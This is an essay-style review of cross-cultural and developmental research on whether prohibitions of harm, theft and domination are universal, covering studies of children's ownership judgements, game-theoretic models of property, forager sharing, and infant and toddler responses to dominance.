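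People in all seven societies judged the acts less severely if they had happened long ago or far away. An authority's approval had the same effect in four societies, and the other three showed a similar tendency that was not statistically significant. The Ukrainian villagers became much more lenient in all three cases. The Yasawans changed their ratings least, and only for distance in time and space. The Californians were in the middle, so the effect also occurs in large, wealthy societies.

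The change could have other explanations. When asked about another society, some participants may have reported what people there would think. Fessler and colleagues admit they can't rule this out, but they argue that it would have shifted ratings by about the same amount for every story, and the shifts varied. This argument isn't very strong, because someone could easily imagine that people long ago tolerated wife-beating but not theft. The three changes also came in a fixed order, and a person asked to rate the same act four times may think the interviewer expects a different answer.

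In *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, Piazza and Sousa (2016) disputed the conclusion. Fessler and colleagues' results give them some support, since participants generally still judged the distant or approved acts to be bad, only less so. Fessler and colleagues replied in *Moral parochialism misunderstood* (2016) that they had tested whether judgments about harm, rights and justice are unaffected by distance and authority. By that standard, even slightly milder judgments of such acts count against universalism if the difference is consistent.

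This standard is too strict for premise 3. Someone can believe that robbery is wrong everywhere and still be angrier about a robbery next door than about one in ancient Egypt. But the softening may weaken the prohibition. If a chief's approval makes a beating seem less bad, a man who already wants to obey the chief has less reason to hold back.

Fessler and colleagues also moved the whole event to another society, so the wrongdoer was as distant as his victim. They did not ask whether a local man may rob a foreigner, so their results are compatible with Handley and Mathew's finding that Kenyan herders' approval depends on the stranger's group. A Turkana man might condemn a theft between two strangers in a distant country and still approve of a raid on the Pokot.

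### Accidents

Societies also differ in how much they excuse accidental harm. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (2016), H. Clark Barrett and his colleagues compared eight small-scale societies with two Western ones, using stories about hitting, theft and other violations. People in every society took intentions and mitigating circumstances into account to some extent, but how much they did so, and for which violations, varied widely. Barrett and his colleagues suggest that the great importance of intentions in industrialized societies may be a fairly recent cultural development.

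This is somewhat at odds with the agreement in five societies that people should forgive accidental mistakes. One explanation is that people can forgive someone and still think he did wrong. Another is that the stakes were lower, since the mistakes in that study involved sweets, whereas in a real-life accident someone can lose an eye or a cow. Differences in how people treat accidents also affect what they see as provocation. If a family sees an accidental death as almost as bad as a murder, it may think it has grounds for revenge.

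Agreement is most secure about unprovoked attacks on members of one's own community. The table compares this case with the others.

| Case | Whom the prohibition protects | Justifications that people accept | How far societies vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovoked attack within the community | Its members, and often strangers too | Few, if any | Little, as far as we know |
| Punishment | People who have not committed an offence | The offence, sometimes only with an authority's approval | Widely, in what counts as an offence and who may punish |
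| Violence over an insult | People who have not given offence | Defence of honour | Widely: a duty for some Pashtun men, while the !Kung have no ideal of honour |
| Painful initiation | People who are not being initiated | Benefit or status for the initiate | Not measured in these surveys |
| Feud | Sometimes not even the innocent relatives of a killer | Shared responsibility within a family | Widely: 90 of 168 societies accepted kin-group vengeance |
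| Raids and war | One's own group, and sometimes its allies | Defence or revenge, but also wealth and glory | Widely, depending on relations between the groups |
| Accidental harm | The victim, though less firmly than against deliberate harm | Lack of intention | Some allowance in all ten societies, but in very different amounts |

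## Ownership and the prohibition of theft

Whether a boy who rides off on a bicycle is stealing it depends on who owns it and what the owner has agreed to. Two societies could therefore condemn theft equally firmly and still disagree about which acts count as theft. Ethnographers have recorded approval of respecting property in most of the societies researchers have checked, but we can't infer from this what people there can own or how they come to own it.

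### Having, owning and being allowed to use

Suppose Ana owns a bicycle and Ben is riding it. Ben possesses the bicycle, meaning that he controls it for now, but Ana still owns it, even when it is out of her sight. Whether Ben is doing wrong depends on whether she has given him permission. If she has lent it to him for the afternoon and Cara pulls him off it, Cara has taken something that Ben was entitled to use, although he never owned it.

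Even adults in one country don't always agree about who owns what. For *People Have Systematically Different Ownership Intuitions in Seemingly Simple Cases*, psychologists asked 120 American adults about simple events in which an object might have changed owners. People agreed about some events but had sharply opposed views about others, and a second group of 120 overestimated how much agreement there was. In another experiment, people's views about ownership predicted whether they thought it acceptable to use, alter or destroy the object. Two people who both think stealing is wrong may therefore still disagree about whether taking a particular object is stealing.

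### Quarrels over toys

Most children use possessive words by the age of two and defend what they regard as theirs, according to *Exploring the first possessor bias in children*. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Dale Hay and Hildy Ross watched pairs of 21-month-olds play together and found that most of their conflicts were over toys. But babies as young as eight months may also show or give toys to parents, siblings and strangers, as Vaish and Tomasello report in *The Early Ontogeny of Human Cooperation and Morality*.

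A toddler who screams when someone takes his truck may simply want the truck, without having any idea of property. Quarrels are more informative when one child owns the toy and another is holding it, because ownership and possession then favour different children. Ross and her colleagues studied such quarrels between young siblings at home. Owners said the toy was theirs, and they tended to win whichever child was holding it. The parents did not consistently take the owner's side, so the children can't have learned to give owners priority just by noticing whom their parents backed.

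*Who Is the Rightful Owner?* suggests that children could understand ownership earlier in cases of giving and stealing than in cases of lost or abandoned things, because adults encourage giving and punish stealing but may rarely intervene when a child picks up something lost or abandoned. A child who finds a ball in the park and keeps it, for example, may never be told that it could still belong to someone.

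The premise that small children everywhere have similar experiences is also less secure for taking than for hitting, because all infants can feel pain but some have no toys of their own. *Ownership reasoning in children across cultures* (Rochat, Robbins and colleagues, 2014) cites a 1979 study of one- to three-year-olds in kibbutzim, Israeli communal settlements. Those in full collective care had fewer conflicts over objects than those in daycare. In rural central Kenya, Kikuyu children share their clothes with their siblings, and any toys they have are usually home-made, such as a ball of rags. They can still quarrel over who gets the ball, but they may have fewer chances to learn that an object still belongs to someone who has put it down.

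### Objecting on someone else's behalf

A child who defends her own toy may be acting out of self-interest, but that is less likely when she defends someone else's. Federico Rossano, Hannes Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello tested two- and three-year-olds in 2011 with an actor who either took an object for himself or tried to throw it away. The object belonged to the actor, the child, or a third party. Children of both ages often protested when the object was their own. Only the three-year-olds protested more about the third party's object than about the actor's.

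The comparison with the actor's own object makes the experiment useful. Throwing away a good hat is equally wasteful whoever owns it, so a child who objected only to the waste would have protested just as much when the actor threw away his own hat. The three-year-olds protested less in that case, so they evidently thought ownership affected what he was allowed to do.

Judging other people's behaviour is easier than leaving their things alone. Kanngiesser, Rossano and colleagues (2019), in *Children's respect for ownership across diverse societies*, tested whether 152 children aged five to seven from four societies would leave a partner's things alone. Each child worked with a partner at an apparatus that held desirable items. The researchers assigned each child one side of the apparatus and marked the items with colours to show who owned them. While the partner was there, most children took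 only their own items. When the partner was away, some children in every society still did so, but the number varied considerably between societies.

A child who leaves things alone only while the owner is watching may be avoiding a fight. Some children in all four societies held back even when their partner was absent, which suggests that respect for ownership is more than fear of the owner. The variation is harder to interpret because some children may have cared less about taking another child's property, while others may not have accepted that sitting on one side of a machine makes a child the owner of the things there, in which case they didn't think of taking them as stealing.

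### What makes a thing someone's

In Western countries, children as young as two or three assume that whoever had a thing first owns it, unless someone tells them otherwise. By four or five, they can also infer that a person who decides whether others may use a thing is its owner. By about five, they have some understanding of how ownership can pass from one person to another and how stealing differs from borrowing.

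Rochat and colleagues compared several such cues across cultures. They tested 176 three- and five-year-olds at seven sites: a well-off and a poor group in Atlanta, a preschool run by the Communist Party in Shanghai, a village of about 1,000 people on the island of Motalava in Vanuatu, rich children and slum children in Rio de Janeiro, and unschooled street children in Recife.

Each child heard stories about two identical dolls who find a toy on a walk and fight over it, both shouting that it is theirs. An experimenter then asked whose toy it was. The information given about the dolls varied between stories. The table shows how often children chose the doll that would own the toy under each possible rule, with both age groups and all sites combined.

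| What the child hears | Doll favoured | Children who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| One doll spent all day building and painting the toy | The maker | 84% |
| One doll lives near the toy and sees it every morning | The neighbour | 76% |
| One doll has many toys and the other has none | The poor doll | 66% |
| One doll saw the toy first, but the other grabbed it first | The one who grabbed it | 48% |
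| Nothing distinguishes the dolls | The doll on the left, an arbitrary choice | 53% |

Children agreed most about the maker. Among five-year-olds, the share who chose the maker ranged from 79% in Vanuatu to 100% among the rich children in Rio, although in three of the seven groups the preference fell just short of statistical significance. In most groups the three-year-olds were guessing, except for the well-off children in Atlanta and the children in Shanghai, about 85% of whom chose the maker. The groups were small, often with only nine to fourteen children of each age, so differences between sites could easily be due to chance.

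Rochat and colleagues had expected first contact to be the most universal rule, partly because even hermit crabs seem to respect it, but children's choices were at chance everywhere. However, the story set seeing the toy first against grabbing it first, so it didn't test whether children care about being first. Children who chose the doll that had only seen the toy tended to keep their answer when asked who should have it and whom they would give it to, while most of those who chose the doll that had grabbed it did not. Adults have also found this conflict difficult. In *Pierson v. Post*, a New York case of 1805, one man was hunting a fox when another killed it and carried it off. The court awarded the fox to the man who had caught it, but one judge dissented.

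The result for making has a similar weakness. A doll that builds a toy has also held it first and knows it best, so the children may have responded to all these cues together rather than to making alone. Even so, no other rule produced as much agreement. Need, for instance, clearly influenced only the five-year-olds in Shanghai and in the well-off Atlanta group, 86% of whom gave the toy to the poor doll.

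The researchers also told each story with a toy that came apart into two equal halves. In Shanghai, 42% of the children divided it at least once, but the children in Vanuatu and the street children in Recife hardly ever did. This surprised Rochat and colleagues, who had expected village children to be especially egalitarian. They concluded that the children in Vanuatu did not dare to take apart a toy that an adult from their own village had given them. If so, a task meant to study children's ideas about property may also measure their obedience.

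### A rule that Kikuyu children adopt late

*Late emergence of the first possession heuristic* (Kanngiesser, Rossano and Tomasello, 2015) tested first possession more fairly. The researchers showed silent videos to 112 Kikuyu children aged five to nine from two rural schools in central Kenya, and to 24 five-year-olds from a kindergarten in Leipzig. In each video, one woman plays briefly with a ball or a necklace and passes it to another woman, who also plays with it and then puts it on the ground between them. The children had to point to the owner.

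Only 14% of the Kikuyu five-year-olds chose the first possessor in at least five of the six videos, compared with 50% of the nine-year-olds and 54% of the German five-year-olds. Kikuyu children of five to seven were at chance as a group. When the researchers later asked 20 of the five-year-olds who had held the ball first, the children pointed to the right woman 81% of the time, so they remembered this but didn't infer that she owned the ball.

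Children answered no differently when the first woman handed the object to the second than when she merely put it down. If they had thought the handover was a gift, which would make the second woman the real owner, their answers should have differed.

Kanngiesser and colleagues argue that their results challenge the idea of an early, innate bias towards first possessors. The results show that the first-possessor rule needn't appear in every child by age three. The difference between the two countries is less certain, since it barely reached statistical significance, and even the German children's preference for the first possessor could have been due to chance. Earlier studies had found the rule in Western two- and three-year-olds, so silent videos may be a difficult way to test for it. Kikuyu adults have a long-established system of family land, so the delay in their children doesn't mean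 that the society lacks ownership.

Children in different countries don't all give labour the same weight when judging ownership. *Chinese preschoolers' ownership reasoning based on first possession heuristic* describes a study in which four-year-olds in Britain, China and Japan watched a person and a robot handle a sheet of paper. If the paper stayed blank, children in all three countries said it belonged to whoever had held it first. If the second one drew a picture on it, most British children said it belonged to the artist, while the Chinese and Japanese children favoured neither. However, Kanngiesser and colleagues cite a study in which Japanese preschoolers, like British ones, transferred ownership to someone who had made something new from another person's materials.

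Disagreement of this kind affects what counts as theft. If a girl draws a horse on a boy's paper and takes the drawing home, someone who thinks her work made the drawing hers will see no theft, while someone who thinks it still belongs to the boy will. They disagree about the act even though they both prohibit theft, so agreement about acts, the second grade of universality, may be weaker for theft than for hitting.

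There is also some evidence that children from quite different groups agree about ownership. The Kikuyu study cites research in which three- to five-year-old Palestinian refugees and middle-class North Americans made similar decisions about disputed land. *Who Is the Rightful Owner?* mentions that American and Chinese five-year-olds both objected to copying another person's ideas, on the grounds that ideas belong to whoever has them first.

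Children don't simply absorb adults' views about ownership. According to *Why Children Believe They Are Owned*, children often say that parents own their children, while adults in the same culture mostly deny it. Some parents made a point of telling the experimenter that they had never taught their child this. The researchers suggest that children think only beings who can't make their own choices can be owned, and that they themselves can't. The finding counts against direct teaching of this belief, but children could still learn from adults which toys or fields belong to whom.

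### A game with two stable rules

In *Ownership*, Friedman (2025) describes the origins of ownership as widely disputed. On one view, ownership is a convention that different peoples have separately found useful for deciding who controls valuable things. On another, people have a natural understanding of it, perhaps descended from the way animals defend territory. Either view might suggest that living together would teach anyone to leave an owner's things alone. A simple game shows how much of this restraint we can expect from interaction alone.

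In the hawk–dove game, which biologists devised to study contests between animals, two players want the same thing. Each can fight or yield. Suppose that the thing is worth 4 and that losing a fight costs 6:

- If one fights and the other yields, the fighter gets 4 and the other gets 0.
- If both yield, they share the thing and get 2 each.
- If both fight, each has an even chance of winning 4 or losing 6, which averages (4 − 6) / 2 = −1.

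Now suppose that one player arrived first, that both can see this, and that everyone in the population follows the rule "fight if owner, yield if not", with the first to arrive counting as the owner. A player who is the owner half the time can expect the following payoffs against them:

| The player's own rule | Payoff as owner | Payoff as non-owner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight if owner, yield if not | 4 | 0 | 2 |
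| Always fight | 4 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Always yield | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Yield if owner, fight if not | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |

The common rule is stable because nobody gains by abandoning it. It also prevents much of the fighting. If the players couldn't tell who had arrived first, the population would settle into fighting two thirds of the time, with an average payoff of only about 0.67.

The reverse rule is just as stable, however. If everyone yields as the owner and fights as the newcomer, each player again averages 2, while someone who always fights gets 1.5 and someone who always yields gets 1. Any difference that both players can see would work equally well. The taller player could take the thing, or whoever saw it first, or whoever made it. Interaction can teach players to follow some rule for avoiding fights without determining which rule. The children in Rochat's study had to make a similar choice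 between the doll that saw the toy and the doll that grabbed it.

Incentives to produce, which are not part of the game, may favour owners. If the newcomer always wins, a woman who makes a basket will lose it to the next person who walks by, and she may stop making baskets. Communities that depend on tools, crops or herds have a good reason to protect the claims of the people who produce them.

Whether respect for ownership is stable also depends on the stakes. If the thing is worth 8 and the loser of a fight still loses 6, two people who fight over it gain an average of 1 each. Someone who always fights then averages 4.5 against people who respect ownership, while those people average only 4 against one another. Respect for ownership should therefore be least stable when people are desperate for what others have, or when a raiding party can take it at little risk.

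The players also don't need a norm against theft. A newcomer may back off only because the owner will fight, as a hermit crab might, and see nothing wrong with taking the thing while the owner is asleep. The game doesn't explain why a three-year-old protests about a stranger's hat.

### Property in a virtual village

Laboratory experiments can show whether people establish property when nobody enforces it. In a 2010 study, the economists Erik Kimbrough, Vernon Smith and Bart Wilson put participants in a virtual village where they could produce two goods, send one another messages and move goods between houses. Nothing stopped them from taking goods from a neighbour's house. In some groups, members agreed to leave one another's goods alone and then prospered by specializing and trading. In other groups, people kept stealing and stayed poorer.

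These results fit the game, in which respect for property can work once others share it, but a group may never reach that point. They are weaker evidence about where the idea of theft comes from, because all the participants were adults who had grown up with property. Those in the thieving groups presumably knew what stealing was but lacked confidence that the others would stop. The successful groups could also make promises by message, unlike 21-month-olds fighting over a toy.

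### Sharing on demand

Foragers present the hardest case for a universal prohibition of theft. In many foraging societies, people ask for some of another's food or tobacco and the holder is expected to hand it over. Anthropologists call this demand sharing, a term Nicolas Peterson popularized in a 1993 article drawing on his work among Aboriginal Australians. Sometimes people take things without asking. In the 1980s, the anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones explained this as "tolerated theft", arguing that a hunter with more meat than he can eat gains little by defending the last pieces against someone hungry enough to fight for them.

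People may have a norm against theft even where anyone can take what they need from whoever has it. The phrase "tolerated theft" describes what people do, and a hunter may tolerate something he considers wrong. The practice of asking also suggests that people recognize some kind of owner. Among the !Kung, the meat of a large animal customarily belongs to the owner of the arrow that killed it, who may have stayed at home during the hunt. The owner has to share the meat but is the one who distributes it.

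Whether this amounts to ownership depends partly on how we define the word. Some scholars whom Friedman discusses consider the right to exclude others the core of ownership, so for them someone who can't refuse a request hardly owns the meat. Others see ownership as a bundle of rights, none of which is essential. By their definition, the arrow's owner does own the meat, but with fewer rights than a shopper has over a steak. Swedish landowners, similarly, generally can't stop people from walking across their land but are still considered its owners.

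On the second account, foragers draw the boundaries of ownership differently. If the neighbours have a claim to part of every large kill, a neighbour who takes a share isn't stealing, and a hunter who keeps everything may be doing wrong. Small children elsewhere also recognize claims of this sort. Vaish and Tomasello report that three-year-olds are more likely to divide a reward equally if they earned it by working together than if they worked alone or received it by luck, even when one of them could easily keep it all. They connect this with early humans, who they believe shared food among everyone who had helped get it.

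The hawk–dove game can also explain why such a rule would last. Suppose a piece of meat is worth 1 to a hunter who has eaten and 5 to a hungry neighbour, and losing a fight still means a loss of 6. Both "the hunter keeps it" and "the hungry one gets it" are stable, because neither person gains by starting a fight that the other expects to win. But if the two take turns as the successful hunter, each averages 0.5 under the first rule and 2.5 under the second. Foragers who can't store meat and don't know who will succeed tomorrow have good reason to prefer the rule that favours the hungry.

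People may share a great deal on demand and still give little unprompted. In the experiment by House and colleagues, Hadza adults were much less likely than Americans to give a reward to an absent, anonymous person. An absent person can't ask, so we should expect roughly this result if sharing depends on requests. It also suggests that the Hadza don't treat everything a person has as common property.

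People in societies with shops and police also sometimes defend taking something by disputing who owns it. *Impaired health in working children* describes two boys who took a bouquet from a flower shop without permission and sold it. When the researcher teased them about it, they said that God had created money for everyone and that they were only taking their share. The researcher replied that one boy's shoes were then hers too, since God had created them. The boy laughed and said that God had created him with his shoes on. The boys may have been making excuses, but their excuses were about ownership, and the joke about the shoes suggests that the boy did not think others could take his own things.

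The evidence from foragers is compatible with every society having some norm against theft, but it is strong evidence that societies disagree about which takings count as theft. To show that a society has no such norm, an anthropologist would have to find that its people don't mind when someone secretly takes something that only its owner had a claim to, such as a neighbour's only knife. Neither praise for sharing meat nor an absence of fights over it can show this. Evidence from children would also help, but Kanngiesser and colleagues noted in 2015 that little was known about how children understand ownership in small-scale societies where they have few or no possessions of their own.

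## Whether domination is prohibited as harm and theft are

A boy can keep other children off a swing by threatening them, without ever hitting anyone or taking anything that is theirs. A norm against this has to prohibit the control itself, and societies have differed widely in whom they let control others, often with the support of law and religion. The evidence is also harder to interpret than the evidence on hitting, because researchers use "dominance" and "domination" to mean several things.

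### Rank, leadership and unchecked power

Research on infants and animals usually defines dominance as the ability to prevail in a conflict, as *Infants' representation of social hierarchies in absence of physical dominance* does. An individual who regularly prevails has a high dominance rank, whether others give way out of fear, respect or habit. Domination, as defined at the start, is narrower because it requires force or threats.

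The philosopher Philip Pettit uses "domination" in another sense. He argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that one person dominates another if the first can interfere in the second's choices at will, without having to consider the second's interests. A kind master who never gives his slave an unwelcome order still dominates him, because the master could stop being kind tomorrow. We can call Pettit's version unchecked power to keep the two ideas apart.

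Suppose a chief decides where his band will camp, and people step aside when he walks past. He has a high rank, but any family that finds him too bossy can join another band, so he leads by consent and his power is limited. Then a drought leaves only one well, which his brothers guard, and nobody can safely leave. If he keeps giving the same sensible orders, he hasn't threatened anyone, but he now has unchecked power. Once he announces that people who disobey him won't drink, he is also controlling them by threat. His rank stays the same throughout, so a child who noticed only who got his way would miss both of the changes that matter here.

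### Infants expect the bigger one to win

Infants do notice who gets his way. In *Big and Mighty*, Thomsen and colleagues (2011) showed them animations of a large block and a small block, each with an eye and a mouth. The blocks first crossed a platform one at a time, in opposite directions. Then both set out at once, bumped into each other in the middle and backed off, three times. Finally, either the large block or the small one bowed down and moved aside, and the other continued across. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so the researchers timed how long the infants watched after each ending. The table gives the averages for 16 infants at each age.

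| Age | Large block gives way | Small block gives way |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 6.0 seconds | 8.2 seconds |
| 9 months | 11.9 seconds | 6.7 seconds |
| 10 months | 21.7 seconds | 14.4 seconds |
| 12–13 months | 29.0 seconds | 18.0 seconds |

From about ten months, infants looked longer when the large block gave way, although the difference at ten months was barely statistically significant. Three control experiments make simpler explanations unlikely. Infants looked about equally long at both endings when a block bowed with no other block present, when it bowed behind the other's back, and when the blocks had no faces and no conflict.

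*Infants distinguish between leaders and bullies* (Margoni, Baillargeon and Surian, 2018) describes a later experiment in which infants of 6 to 12 months expected a character from a group of three to prevail over one from a group of two. A follow-up, *Infants infer third-party social dominance relationships based on visual access*, found that infants expected allies to affect the outcome only if the allies could see the conflict. Fifteen-month-olds also expect whoever won one conflict to win the next, according to the abstract reproduced in Cognition and Culture's *Do infants understand social dominance relations?*. In another study that Margoni and colleagues describe, 17-month-olds who saw one character take an attractive chair from another expected the one who took it to get the larger share of a resource too.

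Thomsen and colleagues point out that nine- and ten-month-olds are too young to have fought for rank themselves, but they may have had toys taken by older siblings and learned that the bigger child usually wins. Whatever its source, this expectation isn't a norm. Someone who expects the heavier of two dogs to get the bone needn't think the lighter one ought to give it up. The infants may have learned early that power brings rewards, but that doesn't yet show whether they mind.

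### Winners, and winners who use force

Children's preferences between characters bear more directly on the question. For *Preferring the Mighty to the Meek* (2016), Thomas, Abramyan and colleagues recruited toddlers aged 21 to 31 months at a children's museum and acted out the same kind of encounter with puppets. An experimenter who didn't know which puppet had won then held both out and asked, "Which one do you like?" Of 22 toddlers, 18 reached for the puppet that the other had yielded to. In a second group, who saw the puppets make similar movements without meeting, 11 of 21 chose the one that had crossed the stage, so the first group wasn't just choosing the puppet that reached its goal.

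In *Toddlers prefer those who win but not when they win by force* (Thomas, Thomsen and colleagues, 2018), 20 of 23 toddlers also chose the winner. But when the winner won by knocking the other puppet down, 18 of 22 toddlers chose the loser. Younger infants favoured the puppet that gave way, and had no preference when both puppets reached their goals without a conflict, according to UC Irvine's *Babies prefer those who defer in conflicts, toddlers pick winners* (2019). The preference seems to switch to winners between 16 and 21 months.

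The toddlers may have rejected the puppet that won by force because it knocked someone over, as they might have if there had been nothing to win. The experiment therefore doesn't show that toddlers accept rank but reject domination. It also didn't include a puppet that got its way by threats alone. In the peaceful version, toddlers liked the winner even though they couldn't know whether the loser yielded out of politeness or fear. A better test would have one puppet raise its arm and the other shrink back without being touched.

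Reaching for a puppet is also a fragile measure, since each child usually chooses only once. The best-known finding of this kind, that infants prefer a helpful puppet to an obstructive one, has often failed to replicate. FORRT's *Young infants prefer prosocial to antisocial others*, from a collection of replication attempts, lists one in which 58% of 24 Norwegian and 57% of 30 Javanese infants chose the helper, which could easily be chance. *Do Infants Prefer Similar Others?*, another replication study, calls for a closer examination of the single-choice method. The preferences in the toddler experiments were much stronger, around 80% or more, but those experiments come from one group of researchers, and the 2016 and 2018 papers may share some children. Toddlers don't favour every sign of dominance. In *Toddlers’ sensitivity to dominance traits from faces*, they looked longer at non-dominant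 faces, perhaps because the dominant ones seemed threatening.

### Obeying a leader and obeying a bully

Margoni and colleagues came closest to testing the distinction between consent and force. They showed 96 infants, about 21 months old, cartoons in which three characters are playing ball when a fourth arrives. If she is a leader, the three bow to her reverently and give her the ball. If she is a bully, she hits each of them on the head with a stick and takes it. Later she comes back, says "Time for bed!", and the three go into a house. The infants then saw either the three stay inside and close their eyes or go back out to play. Their average looking times were as follows, with the two experiments on absent leaders and absent bullies combined:

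| Who gave the order | Infants | The three obey | The three disobey |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader, who then leaves | 32 | 35 seconds | 47 seconds |
| A bully, who then leaves | 32 | 45 seconds | 42 seconds |
| A bully, who stays | 16 | 35 seconds | 44 seconds |
| A friendly character without power, who then leaves | 16 | 43 seconds | 36 seconds |

Infants seemed surprised when the three characters disobeyed an absent leader, but not when they disobeyed an absent bully. If the bully stayed, disobedience did seem to surprise infants. They expected the three to ignore the friendly character, so the leader's authority can't have come merely from being nice. Margoni and colleagues think infants found both obedience and disobedience plausible once the bully had left, since she might come back and hurt someone.

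By their second birthday, children seem able to tell apart two kinds of power that a norm against domination would have to distinguish. Margoni and colleagues acknowledge that toddlers may have learned the difference at home, by noticing that a parent's bedtime order still holds after the parent leaves the room, while a bossy brother's demands can safely be ignored when he isn't there. Infants expect people to obey a bully while she is present to enforce her orders, but none of this shows that they think she is wrong to give them.

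### How older children treat people with power

Five- and six-year-olds can say which kind of leader they would rather follow. In *Children’s social evaluation toward prestige-based and dominance-based powerholders*, Amakusa, Meng and Kanakogi (2022) told 39 children at a kindergarten in Osaka three pairs of stories. In one pair, children listen to one boy because he is good at fighting and they are afraid of him, and to another because he is good at skipping rope and teaches them how. In another pair, a frightening king keeps the peace by violently scolding wrongdoers, and a kind king keeps it by sharing what he knows.

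Out of three choices, the children picked the person with prestige an average of 2.90 times as a friend and 2.74 times as a leader to follow. They also gave him the better of two chairs 2.49 times. The researchers treat the chair answers as predictions, but the experimenter asked who "should" sit there, so some children may have been saying who deserved the chair. Most of those who chose the person with prestige explained that he was kind or something similar. Children could prefer kind leaders and still think that frightening ones are allowed to rule, and nobody asked them whether it was wrong to threaten people.

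Attitudes towards dominant people may differ between countries. Amakusa and colleagues cite a study in which Japanese preschoolers were more likely than French ones to believe a subordinate person over a dominant one. The study concerns whom children trust for information rather than whose conduct they approve of, but it is a reason not to generalize from one kindergarten in Osaka.

Observations of children's behaviour also give a mixed picture. *Modeling children's moral development in postwar Taiwan through naturalistic observations* reports that village children whom others bossed around were also more likely to receive comfort. Older children led, scolded and dominated more than younger ones, in keeping with local norms that give them moral authority. *Positive and Negative Leadership in Late Childhood* identified a group of popular leaders who often bullied others. They had fewer friends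 than leaders who defended their classmates, and more children rejected them. *Exploring the peer status prototypes* describes earlier research in which middle-school students gained influence through either fighting or friendly persuasion, although the bullies were less liked. So children can dislike being controlled by threats and still let the person making them lead.

### Foragers who keep their leaders in check

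The best evidence for a norm against domination comes from adults. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1993) argued that many small societies have no powerful rulers because their members keep themselves equal on purpose. In his account, followers dominate their leaders, guided by a shared disapproval of hierarchy and especially of bossiness. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy. Other scholars had mostly attributed the lack of rulers to ecological or social conditions, such as moving around too much to accumulate wealth.

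A summary of Boehm's work by Southern Illinois University Edwardsville lists the ways followers restrain a leader. They start with cool greetings, criticism, gossip and ridicule. If he tries to command them, they may openly disobey, ostracize him, or leave him behind. In extreme cases, they expel or kill him. Good leaders know this and are generous and modest. The anthropologist Richard Lee described how !Kung hunters in southern Africa make fun of a successful hunter's meat, telling him that it is skin and bones and hardly worth carrying home. They told Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat comes to think of himself as a chief, and that they can't accept this.

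That explanation is good evidence of a norm, because it gives a reason for stopping anyone who starts to act like a chief. Without it, self-interest could explain the same behaviour, since men who each want to avoid being bossed around can gang up on a bully without thinking that bullying is wrong. *American Scientist*'s review of Boehm's book *Hierarchy in the Forest* describes an ethos that forbids aggression and self-importance and promotes generosity, which is more than a temporary alliance against one man.

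The killings are more ambiguous. Lee also reported that a !Kung community jointly killed a man who had killed at least two people. His neighbours may have acted because of the murders, because he terrified them, or both. If most of the would-be rulers whom foragers execute are also killers, the executions are partly evidence about norms against harm.

Boehm's foragers also use threats to control those who threaten them. This can be consistent, just as it is consistent to condemn unprovoked hitting and allow self-defence. But their norm against domination mainly protects the people with a say in the group's affairs, often the adult men or heads of households. A man may refuse orders from other hunters and still expect his wife to obey him.

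More recently, in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene* (2022), Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued against the common view that nearly all our ancestors lived in small, mobile, egalitarian bands. They point out that where food was rich and reliable, foragers often settled down and developed large, unequal societies. On the Pacific Northwest coast of North America, for example, fishing peoples had hereditary nobles and kept slaves. If foragers in similar environments did the same in the distant past, whether people restrain their leaders may depend on how easily they can leave and how hard it is to hoard food. People would then have a norm against domination where they can enforce it, and might lose it when they no longer can.

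Boehm's evidence shows that people in many separate places have condemned domination, but not that people everywhere do. In a passage quoted by the P2P Foundation, he notes that people in chiefdoms, kingdoms and states have marked hierarchies, as African great apes do.

### Slavery, caste and obedient wives

Many societies have upheld domination as right. A slave owner controls nearly everything another person does, by force if necessary, and for much of recorded history, courts helped enforce that control. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions slavery as a practice that societies once accepted and now prohibit. Caste systems assign people a rank at birth and may punish those who don't show the deference their rank requires. In Bhubaneswar, respondents accepted a husband beating his wife for going to the cinema against his orders.

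That last case shows how accepting domination narrows the other prohibitions. People who believe a wife owes her husband obedience can see her trip to the cinema as an offence and the beating as a punishment. Someone who accepts a master's right to give orders can therefore accept a great deal of violence while sincerely condemning unprovoked harm.

A defender of universality could reply that these societies did prohibit domination, but only of certain people. In the early sixth century BC, Solon banned loans in Athens for which debtors pledged their own bodies, so that Athenians would no longer become one another's slaves through debt, but they continued to own foreigners. This resembles the Turkana norm against raiding, which protects fellow Turkana but not the Pokot. The Athenian exception was much larger, though, because it covered people who lived in the same city, often in the same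 house, rather than an outside enemy. Counting the free women who were under a male relative's control, the unprotected people made up most of the city's adults.

Another possible reply is that people who defend hierarchy generally feel they have to justify it. Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature and benefit from having a master. He was answering contemporaries who thought slavery unjust because it rests on force. If even a slave-owning society produced this objection, and defenders of slavery had to claim that it was good for slaves, perhaps people assume by default that controlling others by force is wrong. This is the best argument for a universal norm here, but one philosophical debate in one city is limited evidence. Claiming to benefit the people one controls is also a much easier excuse to make than the usual excuses for hitting, because anyone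 in charge can make it, and can use it to justify every order.

We also know more about what rulers thought of these arrangements than about what their subjects thought. Cecilia Wainryb and Turiel interviewed members of a Druze community in northern Israel for a study published in 1994. Women often considered it unfair that husbands and fathers controlled what wives and daughters did, although many also thought it wise to obey because of what might happen if they didn't. An ethnographer who recorded only that wives in this community defer to their husbands could mistake their caution for agreement. But the study is also evidence that people who exercise domination and people who live under it disagree about it within one community.

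Ethnographers have recorded approval of deference. It was one of the seven kinds of cooperation that Curry and colleagues looked for in 60 societies, and the coders found no passage that described it as bad. Approval of deference isn't necessarily approval of domination, because people may defer to a wise elder whom they could ignore. The coders didn't separate deference given freely from deference that people can't safely refuse, so the finding doesn't count directly against Boehm, but it does make it harder to believe that people everywhere object to hierarchy as such.

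### A weaker case than for harm and theft

The case for a universal prohibition is weaker for domination than for harm or theft, partly because researchers have not studied domination properly. They have asked adults in very different places to judge plain cases of assault and robbery, but seem not to have run a comparable survey about a man who controls his neighbours purely by threats. A narrow norm may still prove very widespread, such as one against using threats to control people whom the community regards as one's equals. The teasing of !Kung hunters and the low standing of playground bullies would both fit this norm.

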